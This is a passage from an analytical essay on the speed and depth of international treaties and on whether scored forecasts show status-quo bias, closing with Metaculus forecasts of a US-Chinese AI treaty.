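With only ten cases, chance alone can produce a split that looks like strong evidence, such as a feature that appears in four of the five fast cases and one of the five slow ones. If a feature found in five of the ten cases were spread among them at random, it would appear in at least four of the fast ones about 10% of the time (26 of the 252 possible arrangements). With seven unrelated features of this kind to test, there is a 53% chance that at least one would show such a split by luck.

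The real features are also related, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Montreal Protocol had substitutes in development, a leading state, years of groundwork and a target date, so no one can tell from its speed which of these mattered most. Knowing how a treaty turned out can also influence judgements about whether a substitute was "available" or a threshold "reachable".

The largest problem is selection on the outcome. These ten cases were chosen because they are well known for being fast or slow, and half of them are fast by design. Suppose only one in ten treaty proposals led to a fast agreement, and a feature appeared in 80% of fast cases and 20% of the rest. A new proposal with that feature would then have a 31% chance of being fast. Assuming that half of all proposals are fast, as in this sample, would put the chance at 80%.

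## Tests of whether fast agreements are shallow

Governments may have agreed to these treaties quickly because the treaties required little of them. Governments have a good record of keeping their promises, but that may be for the same reason, so the record doesn't show whether the treaties were shallow.

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, drew the optimistic conclusion from that record that states usually comply with treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. The Chayeses thought most violations came from unclear texts, weak administrations or unexpected economic and social change. They favored better management, such as technical aid and open reporting, and saw little role for threats.

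Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, disputed the conclusion drawn from states' record of compliance, though not the record itself. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

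### Measuring depth

Ideally, a treaty's depth would be the share of all possible gains from cooperation that it captures. Nobody can observe that share, so Downs and colleagues defined depth more simply, as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

This still requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can assume that states would have kept behaving as they did when they signed, or that existing trends would have continued. The choice can change the answer. If pollution was already falling by 5% a year, a treaty requiring a 20% cut over five years looks substantial under the first assumption, but under the second it requires nothing that wouldn't have happened anyway.

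Some well-known arms agreements were shallow by either method. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at what each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%.

The START treaty of 1991 is harder to fit into the argument. It cut the warheads it covered by about 40% and had no provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues were reluctant to count it as deep, because the Soviet system whose behaviour served as the baseline had since collapsed. Their reluctance is reasonable, but it shows how easily a counterexample can be reclassified as support when the baseline is disputed.

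### Why deep agreements need enforcement

Downs and colleagues illustrated their argument with two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut grows, the reward for cheating rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. The only penalty in the model is that the other country stops cooperating for a while.

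With an interest rate of 5%, a threat to stop cooperating for two periods is enough to protect a 5% tariff cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments. Even a threat never to cooperate again can protect cuts only up to about 37%, so the two countries would need some other penalty to sustain a deeper cut.

Enforcement matters less where nobody gains by cheating. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives procedures for reporting nuclear accidents as an example. Governments may disagree about which procedure to use, but once they choose one, they do better by following it. The 1986 notification convention, the quickest in the earlier comparison, was therefore the kind of treaty that needs little enforcement.

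The history of oil pollution fits the model well. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier to check, so the penalty doesn't fully explain the improvement.

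The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its members than most arms agreements, and compliance suffered as a result. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. Downs and colleagues doubted that clearer wording or technical help would have prevented these violations.

Downs later published figures on 50 environmental treaties in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through national law. He and his colleagues scored each treaty's depth by how much members' behaviour had changed since signing. The correlation between depth and strength of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

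The correlation supports the theory, but it has weaknesses. The depth score counts every change after signing as an effect of the treaty, including changes that new technology would have caused anyway. Only ten treaties specify sanctions, so a few cases could account for much of the result. The correlation also doesn't show whether states add enforcement to treaties that are already demanding or whether enforcement makes states change more.

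### The dispute over Montreal

The Montreal Protocol is the most important test, because advocates of quick agreements cite it so often. Downs and colleagues classed it as shallow, relying partly on a draft by the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler. In a related paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), Sandler and Murdoch suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

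Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with governments acting alone. Every country benefits from a healthier ozone layer, whoever pays for it. Economic theory predicts that richer countries will voluntarily pay for more protection, so cuts should rise with national income after accounting for differences in how much countries value the ozone layer. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern, and the relationship was nearly linear.

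Twelve years later, Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emissions figures were estimates that the World Resources Institute, an American research group, had used to fill gaps in its data. These estimates showed larger cuts than the figures countries had reported to UNEP. Wagner also argued that the estimation method had probably created the link with income.

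As a simplified example, suppose a researcher has no emissions data for two countries, so assumes that emissions are proportional to national income and that both countries cut them by 10%. The country with twice the income will then appear to have made twice the cut, whatever it really did. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, he could reject the straight-line relationship.

Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009), defending the original data because policymakers at the time had nothing better. They argued that governments respond to what they believe other countries are doing, so the model should use the figures available to them. They also questioned the UNEP data because large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before converting their factories, which would distort the cuts calculated from their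 reports.

The reply is only partly convincing. A government may well have relied on published estimates of other countries' emissions, but the test was meant to explain each country's own cuts. Using an estimate that overstates those cuts produces a wrong result even if everyone believed the estimate. The point about stockpiles is stronger, because it means Wagner's replacement data may be wrong too.

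The original test also could not have ruled out cooperation, even with better data, because Murdoch and Sandler showed only that the cuts were consistent with countries acting alone. A treaty that required the same percentage cut from every country would also produce larger cuts in countries with larger economies, if those countries used more CFCs. Governments had been planning a protocol since 1985, so some of the cuts may have been an early response to it.

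Companies could also anticipate the treaty. The protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, so any producer that guessed this would have had a reason to make more CFCs that year. A higher baseline would have made the later percentage cuts easier than they looked. Stockpiling could then have raised output again just before the limits began. Production in those years is therefore an unreliable guide to what would have happened without a treaty.

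Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation, and concluded that the Montreal Protocol did more than record what countries would have done anyway. Longden (2014) examined whether CFC emissions rise as a country develops and then fall by themselves once it is rich enough. He found no evidence of this after allowing for policy effort and for biases in earlier estimates.

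Studies of ratification are less consistent. In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) found little sign that countries' decisions to ratify depended on their largest trading partners, and rejected free riding as the reason some stayed out. They thought most governments acted without regard to what others did, which would fit a treaty that each country found worthwhile by itself.

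Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates instead of a yes-or-no decision to ratify. In his model, the benefit of joining grows over time, and each new member can make others more eager to join or more willing to wait. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this paper for the view that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol led to more. If so, the treaty changed what governments did. But in the model, states may hurry either because joining has become less of a burden or because others have joined, so quick ratification is ambiguous.

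The claim that Montreal's first limits merely recorded existing plans is therefore unproven, and the best-known evidence for it is unreliable. The claim is most plausible for the first 20% cut, which Shultz thought American industry could make with existing products, and least plausible for the complete phase-out. The parties did not agree to the phase-out until 1990, and Murdoch and Sandler's test did not cover it.

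A sulphur treaty from the same period is a clearer example of shallowness. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. According to Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, the countries that signed had already made, on average, two thirds of that cut.

### Broad or deep

Barrett's work on self-enforcing treaties, which have no outside authority to punish violators, suggests that governments often have to choose between a shallow treaty with many members and a demanding one with few. In Arce and Sandler's summary of the result, the treaties that governments are most likely to agree on are those that achieve little.

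The pollution game from the discussion of tipping treaties shows why, if it is played with ten countries and no trade. A country that makes a full cut pays 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. Suppose that whenever a member cheats, the others stop cutting until the cheat has made a full cut alone. When the cheat makes that cut, each of the others gets 2 and pays nothing.

They will carry out this threat only if waiting is at least as good as forgiving the cheat immediately. With *k* members each making a share *s* of a full cut, the agreement is worth *s*(2*k* − 5) to each member, and the threat is believable only if that value is no more than 2. If the agreement were worth more, the others would prefer to forgive, and cheating would go unpunished.

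| Members | Largest share of a full cut each can be held to | Total, in full cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 67% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.3 |

A treaty can include all ten countries only if it requires each to make about an eighth of a full cut. Three countries making full cuts would reduce pollution more than twice as much, although everyone would be best off if all ten made full cuts. These numbers depend on members being able to punish one another only by polluting. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol make stronger threats possible, so a treaty can be both broad and deep.

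Treaties can also avoid the trade-off between broad membership and depth by asking different things of different members. Michael Gilligan showed in a 2004 model that the trade-off disappears if members do not all have to adopt the same policy. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the Paris Agreement went further by letting every country choose its own target. Letting countries choose removes the obstacle to joining, but it leaves the treaty's depth up to each government.

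The results of the largest statistical test of the trade-off are less pessimistic than Barrett's theory. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted the ratifications that 211 global environmental treaties had received by 2006. After allowing for how long each treaty had been open, they compared treaties with and without certain features.

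| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | no significant difference |
| Enforcement | no significant difference |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Financial or technical help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more |

Bernauer and colleagues found that numerical targets discouraged countries from joining treaties, but monitoring and enforcement clauses apparently did not. They concluded that governments need not always weaken a treaty to attract members. However, they recognised that many of the enforcement clauses may have had no real force, in which case countries had no reason to avoid them. They could record only whether a clause existed, because finer distinctions proved unreliable.

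These features are also imperfect measures of depth. The Helsinki Protocol had a precise target, but most of its members had nearly met it already. The very large figure for help to developing countries probably doesn't reflect the money alone, since negotiators are likely to offer such help when they want almost every country to join. The sample also includes only concluded treaties. If the deepest proposals never became treaties, these figures understate the trade-off.

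### The 2022 review of treaty effects

A treaty's depth depends on what it requires, not on the effect it has. In 2022 a team led by Mathieu Poirier and Steven Hoffman published the first systematic review of research on the effects of treaties. According to Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured an effect. Only 82 reported enough detail to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

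Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security, the combined studies found no significant effect in the intended direction. A few treaties were associated with harm, such as an increase in child labour in countries that had joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reported that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by larger groups of countries also tended to have weaker effects, as Barrett's theory would predict.

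These results support Downs and colleagues on enforcement, although Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. But a trade treaty's text doesn't show all the ways it can be enforced, because countries can retaliate on their own. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT, the world trade agreement of the time.

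The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes governments' behaviour more than the legal obligations do. Another explanation is that governments sign when they are already about to change, in which case the treaty would have caused little of the improvement that appears around the time of signature.

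A finding of "no measurable effect" does not show that a treaty had no effect, particularly when there are few good studies of it. The average also hides large differences between treaties. Forecasters can learn from a review of this kind that a signed treaty often changes less than its supporters hope, but they cannot use it to determine whether the Montreal Protocol or the landmine ban worked.

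### When shallow agreements deepen

Supporters of modest treaties reply that the first text is only a beginning. In the most ambitious version of this argument, every state should be invited, the first duties should be soft, and decisions should need near-unanimity. Its proponents expect governments to learn from one another and gradually come to want more.

Downs tested this with 21 of his 50 environmental treaties. Fourteen followed the soft and inclusive approach. The other seven started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states. The typical treaty among these seven was 53% deeper, and the difference remained significant after he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft treaties appeared to have achieved nothing.

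The seven treaties also gained members despite their strict terms, with membership growing by an average of 308%. The sample is small, at 21 treaties, and the comparison uses the same rough depth score. The result still counts against the belief that treaties with weak initial terms usually become stronger.

Several agreements did deepen:

- The Montreal Protocol went from halving CFC use to ending it.
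- GATT cut tariffs over many rounds of talks. Until the 1990s a country could veto a ruling against itself, but under the new World Trade Organization rulings took effect unless every member objected.
- European states gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish violations when they agreed to closer integration in the Maastricht Treaty.

In the trade and European cases, enforcement became stronger as the commitments grew. Elsewhere, cheaper alternatives helped. European governments were able to ban oil-based drilling fluids in the North Sea after companies developed water-based ones, and substitutes for CFCs made deeper cuts easier. Downs and colleagues themselves thought that technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

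Agreements without either advantage have often stayed weak. Mediterranean countries agreed on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions routinely broke their catch limits, because no government wanted to restrain its own fleet while others overfished. Compliance improved only after coastal states gained control of the waters within 200 miles of their shores and could police them.

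A shallow treaty is a more promising start if its members can tighten it easily, penalise cheating and expect the cost of compliance to fall. Without these conditions, a quick first agreement may stay weak.

### Speed and depth compared

None of these studies compares the speed of treaties with their depth. Bernauer and colleagues come closest. They controlled for how long each treaty had been open, so their result means that treaties with numerical targets gathered ratifications about 30% more slowly. This is some evidence that demanding treaties are slower, but it covers only the ratification stage and relies on numerical targets, an imperfect sign of depth.

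The cases in the earlier comparison point the same way, with exceptions.

| Agreement | Speed | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | very fast | low, because few states would gain by breaking it |
| Paris Agreement | very fast to enter into force | low in law, because countries choose their own targets |
| Partial test ban | fast once inspections were dropped | moderate, because testing continued underground |
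| Landmine ban | fast to negotiate | high for members with large stocks, low for those without mines, none for the holdouts |
| Montreal phase-out dates of 1990 and 1992 | fast | high compared with the 1987 limits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | slow | high for states with stockpiles |
| Kyoto amendment for 2013–2020 | slow | very low, because the targets expired the day it took effect |

Negotiators can save time by dropping demanding provisions such as inspections, which the partial test ban left out and the Chemical Weapons Convention kept. But other causes of speed, such as low entry thresholds and earlier preparation, don't necessarily affect an agreement's depth. The Montreal phase-outs were both quick and demanding. Slow agreements can also be shallow, as with the Kyoto amendment, which took governments years and ended up requiring almost nothing.

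## What scored forecasts show about bias

Even a demanding treaty may surprise observers only because their forecasts were poor. If status-quo bias makes them expect too little change, diplomatic breakthroughs should regularly come sooner than they forecast. Testing this requires a record of many forecasts, including some for agreements that never happened.

In the available records, forecasters expect too much change over the next few years slightly more often than too little. But very few of the scored questions concern agreements between states, and hardly any cover events more than five years ahead.

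### Judging forecasters only by the agreements that happened

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 possible agreements a 10% chance. About ten should happen. Historians then write about those agreements, because the others left no treaty to write about. The forecasters look far too pessimistic because they had said that every one of those agreements was unlikely.

This is selection on the outcome, which hides whether the forecasters were biased. The table shows what happens if they give every agreement a 10% chance but the correct probability is different.

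| Correct probability | Agreements that happen | Average forecast for those agreements | Error across all 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 | 10% | 5 points too high |
| 10% | about 10 | 10% | none |
| 30% | about 30 | 10% | 20 points too low |

The average forecast for the successful agreements is 10% in all three rows. Famous fast treaties therefore cannot show whether forecasters are too pessimistic or accurate unless the failures are counted too.

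Looking only at agreements that succeeded also makes reckless forecasters look good. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If ten of the 100 agreements succeed, a forecaster who gives each one a 10% chance scores 0.09 on average over all 100, and one who gives each a 90% chance scores 0.73. On the ten successes alone, the accurate forecaster scores 0.81 and the reckless one scores 0.01.

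*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 cases. It compared an ideal forecast with one that added a large fixed amount to every prediction. The ideal forecast had an average error of 0.64, against 2.51 for the inflated one. When only the highest 5% of outcomes were kept, the inflated forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

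People who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody checks a prediction of an extreme event that fails to occur, while a correct one brings great personal benefit. Campaigners who predict that every treaty is close will be right about the fast ones. Steve Goose correctly forecast a landmine ban, but the Federation of American Scientists was equally hopeful about a chemical weapons treaty in 1987 and was wrong by years.

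The solution is to group events by forecast instead of outcome. Researchers can take every event that forecasters gave a 10% chance and count how many happened. This tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasts, which lasted almost 20 years. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and collected more than 82,000 predictions. For each question, the forecasters divided ten points among three possible outcomes, as Jason Collins describes in *Expert Political Judgment*. For example, they might judge whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election.

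*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. The experts were too sure of themselves, but these figures don't show whether they were biased toward expecting change or continuity, because an "impossible" outcome can be either.

Two accounts of Tetlock's 2005 book describe the opposite of status-quo bias. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that simple rules extending the recent past into the future did better than the experts.

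The format of the questions may explain part of this. When the three options are continuity and change in either direction, an expert who has no idea and divides the probability evenly gives change about two thirds. Incentives may also explain some of it. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock said that an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia gets more media attention than one who expects things to stay much the same.

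The study's results were also less damning than its reputation. Experts struggled to beat base rates when predicting changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. The Journal of Accountancy compared them to monkeys throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reply in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study never showed this.

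### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all of these forecasts.

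The countries were chosen because change there was plausible but uncommon. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change. The table compares the 25-year forecasts for changes that happened with those for changes that did not, listing non-experts first and experts second.

| Subject | Average forecast where change happened | Average forecast where it did not | Average error over all forecasts |
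|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 52% and 72% | 13% and 9% | 6 points too high |
| Border changes | 41% and 37% | 14% and 14% | 3 points too low |

The nuclear forecasts show how badly selecting cases by their outcome can mislead. The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons across all the countries taken together, but someone who looked only at India, Pakistan and North Korea, the countries that did become declared nuclear powers, would conclude that they had underestimated it.

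The border forecasts are the best evidence of status-quo bias from scored forecasts, although the bias is small. It was clearest in the five-year forecasts, which gave an average chance of change of about 7%, while about 10% of the borders changed. Forecasters would seem to have been about 60 points too low if judged only on the borders that changed within 25 years, but their actual average error was 3 points.

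In both subjects, forecasters also did better than a rule that always predicts no change. Averaged over the three periods, their Brier score was 0.05 on nuclear weapons, against 0.08 for the rule, and 0.09 on borders, against 0.15. They were fairly good at identifying the places where change would happen.

These results come from just 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who judged about one country a minute. The scale moved in steps of ten points, so anyone who thought the risk was 3% had to write down zero. Zeros made up 65% of the forecasts, and this rounding alone could create an average error of a few points. The forecasts were also about border changes rather than treaties. Governments can negotiate a border change, but the changes included those between Russia and Ukraine and between Russia and Georgia, which were not negotiated.

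### Questions that ask whether something will happen

The Good Judgment project collected far more forecasts, over much shorter periods. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, covers 2,860 volunteers who answered hundreds of questions about world events between 2011 and 2014. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. According to the abstract, they were overconfident by 3% on average, and by only 1% if they had training and worked in teams. With 3% overconfidence, a group that was 80% confident on average would have been right about 77% of the time.

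Overconfidence of this kind rises whether people are too sure that a government will fall or too sure that it will survive. The 3% figure therefore rules out a large general error, but forecasters could still have been too cautious about some kinds of event and too bold about others.

The choice of questions is one reason to expect forecasts to be too bold. Organisers tend to ask about possibilities in the news, which makes those possibilities seem likelier than they are, according to *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*. One question asked whether Marine Le Pen would stop being a candidate for the French presidency before 10 April 2012. She remained a candidate, as nearly all do at that stage, but reading the question leads people to think of ways she might not.

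Public forecasting sites show this error more directly. On Metaculus, where volunteers forecast events, only about 29% of the yes-or-no questions resolved by late 2019 had come out "yes". That share doesn't prove bias, since forecasters may have expected it. But in a set of 798 resolved questions, the volunteers' combined forecasts matched the results well only when the answer was less than a year away. Over longer periods, events happened less often than they had predicted.

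PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, showed the same pattern in more than 47,000 predictions. Among the more active users, the best simple correction for forecasts made one to three years ahead lowered 50% to about 35% and 20% to about 8%. Raising those forecasts to allow for status-quo bias would have made them less accurate.

Most questions on these sites ask whether something new will happen, so expecting too many "yes" answers mostly means expecting too much change. On some questions, though, "yes" meant no change, as when Good Judgment asked whether Greece would remain in the EU and whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria.

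Markets where people bet real money seem to have little bias in either direction. Zucker reports in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that events priced at 70% on Polymarket and Kalshi have happened about 70% of the time, over tens of thousands of questions. That average covers every subject on which people bet, so prices for diplomatic agreements could be consistently too low without affecting it much.

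### Resolved questions about agreements

Moore and colleagues published their list of questions, so those about agreements can be examined separately. On a broad count that includes trade deals, military pacts and loans from the International Monetary Fund, about 26 questions were about whether states would reach, sign or ratify an agreement with one another or with an international body.

Six of the 26 questions closed before their deadlines, which normally means the event had happened. The other 20 ran to the deadline, so the answer was presumably "no" or "not yet".

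| Agreement | Question opened | Days until it closed |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization approves Russia's membership terms | September 2011 | 106 |
| All 17 eurozone countries ratify a larger bailout fund | October 2011 | 9 |
| Ireland ratifies the European Fiscal Compact | March 2012 | 88 |
| Sudan and South Sudan sign a border security agreement | September 2012 | 2 |
| EU governments approve a banking union | November 2012 | 37 |
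| Iran agrees to limit uranium enrichment | November 2013 | 17 |

The 23% success rate is a reminder that most proposed agreements do not arrive on time, but it cannot show whether forecasters were biased, because the list does not include their forecasts. Even with the forecasts, 26 questions would be too few to detect anything but a very large error. If forecasters had correctly given each agreement a 15% chance, they would have expected about four successes, but six or more would still have occurred by chance about 18% of the time.

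The effective sample is smaller still, because the questions overlap. At least five involve Iran, and three concern the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. All were open for less than ten months. None was about when governments would adopt a new global treaty or when it would enter into force, although governments adopted both the Arms Trade Treaty and the Minamata Convention on mercury during the tournament.

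The tournament also missed the clearest diplomatic surprise of those years, because the organisers never asked whether Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention. They opened their first question about a UN resolution on Syria's chemical weapons on 11 September 2013, after John Kerry had mentioned a handover and Russia had taken up the idea. Forecasters were estimating how quickly the Security Council would act on a breakthrough already under way.

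The way tournaments choose questions seriously limits what they can show about status-quo bias. The questions come from people who follow the news, so they include many possible events that attract attention but never happen, and they leave out events that nobody thought to ask about. Forecasters could therefore expect too much change on the questions they receive and still underestimate how often diplomacy produces something unexpected.

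### AI and climate technology in the existential risk tournament

In 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a 2025 report on the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by then.

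Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and experts gave 24.6%. The largest miss was on gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

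In an earlier experiment with similar results, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the actual scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

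Underestimates of AI progress don't show whether forecasts of AI agreements are also too low. An AI company can raise a test score by itself, but an agreement needs the consent of several governments. Faster progress in AI could push those governments towards a treaty or make them less willing to accept limits.

Forecasters in the same tournament also erred in the other direction, expecting climate technology to advance much faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The forecasters were too cautious about one technology and too hopeful about another, which does not fit a general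 bias towards the status quo.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or trends that continued. Tetlock's long-range forecasters beat the same rule, but more had changed over the 25 years involved. How well the rule performs depends heavily on which questions people ask and how far ahead they forecast.

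The resolved questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Their results don't include a score for treaty forecasts. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

### The case for status-quo bias

Supporters of the status-quo explanation can accept nearly all of this evidence. Most of it concerns ordinary events over short periods, where continuity is usually the right guess. They would expect forecasters to fail when conditions are new and past frequencies no longer apply.

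Zucker argues that when experts have no comparable case, they too often assume nothing will happen until they have undeniable evidence that it is happening. His example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox asked whether the virus would cause a deadly pandemic and answered "No". Zucker also thinks experts' incentives encourage this assumption. The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but wrote more cautiously in public because she did not want to sound alarmist.

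Diplomats and analysts may behave the same way. An official who privately thinks a treaty has a 30% chance risks looking naive by saying so, and loses little by calling it unlikely. Published expectations would then be lower than private ones, and a breakthrough would seem more surprising than it was. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, so the direction of the error would depend on whose statements survive.

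The pandemic example has its own weakness, because Zucker chose it knowing how it ended. Journalists who dismissed earlier outbreaks that soon died out were right, and few people remember their articles. Zucker accepts that most predicted catastrophes never happen and that continuity is a reasonable default for most questions.

Part of his complaint is about decisions more than forecasts. He argues that people should prepare for an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth. Likewise, a government may be wise to prepare a negotiating position for a treaty it gives a 10% chance of going ahead. If the treaty goes ahead and the government has not prepared, that failure is not evidence that 10% was too low.

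Stronger support comes from how people judge probability over long periods. If an agreement has a constant 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, the probability is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance in one period and *n* is the number of periods. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their forecasts too little for longer periods. Someone who thinks a treaty unlikely this decade may therefore underestimate how likely it is within a generation.

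This error would matter most for treaties that take decades, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. The chance of an agreement may change over time, which would make the formula wrong. A first estimate that is too high can also offset a later increase that is too small. The nuclear forecasts were too high over 25 years even though forecasters tended to raise them too slowly.

Long-range forecasts are too scarce to settle the matter. Fewer than 3% of predictions on PredictionBook were for more than five years ahead, and in those too, users expected events to happen more often than they did. But these were hobbyists' questions on all kinds of subjects, over little more than a decade.

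Treaties also tend to arrive in groups, as verified arms agreements did in the 1990s, so the bias that appears in even a long forecasting record may depend on the period it covers. Forecasters who gave such agreements the same reasonable average probability throughout would have looked too pessimistic in the 1990s and too optimistic in the 2000s. To do better, they would have had to notice that conditions for agreement had changed, and raising all their forecasts to correct for status-quo bias would not have helped them do that.

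## Forecasts of AI agreements and their results so far

Few scored forecasts concern treaties, and fewer concern treaties on AI. Most of the AI forecasts are about the United States and China, the two leading developers of the technology, and will not resolve until 2030 or later. The few results so far are mixed.

### Two questions about a US-Chinese treaty

Metaculus has asked two very similar questions about the US and China joining a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks when both countries will have signed one. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks when both will be party to one, which normally also requires ratification. The table adds slightly older Metaculus figures for the second question.

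| By the start of | Both have signed (January 2025) | Both are party (October 2024) | Both are party (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 20% | 19% |
| 2035 | 59% | 30% | 30% |
| 2040 | 71% | 37% | 40% |

Only 19 people had answered the signature question, so a few new respondents could have changed its figures a lot. The July 2025 figures predate all the US-Chinese talks of 2026.

Signing should get a higher probability than joining, because governments often sign treaties and never ratify them. The United States signed both the Kyoto Protocol and the comprehensive test ban without ratifying either. If the same people had given the 35% for signing and the 20% for joining, their forecasts would imply a 57% chance that two countries that had both signed by 2030 had also joined by then. That would be quite optimistic for a treaty signed in, say, 2028. The United States took more than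 four years to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention after signing it, though it joined the Paris Agreement within five months by avoiding a Senate vote.

The two sets of forecasts also rise differently over longer periods. If a treaty has a constant 35% chance of being signed in any five-year period, the probability is 58% after ten years and 73% after fifteen, almost exactly matching the forecasts. A constant 20% chance would give 36% and 49%, but the forecasts for joining rose only to 30% and 37%. Those respondents either expected the five-year chance of a treaty to shrink after 2030 or raised their estimates too slowly for longer periods, a common error in Tetlock's long-range forecasts.

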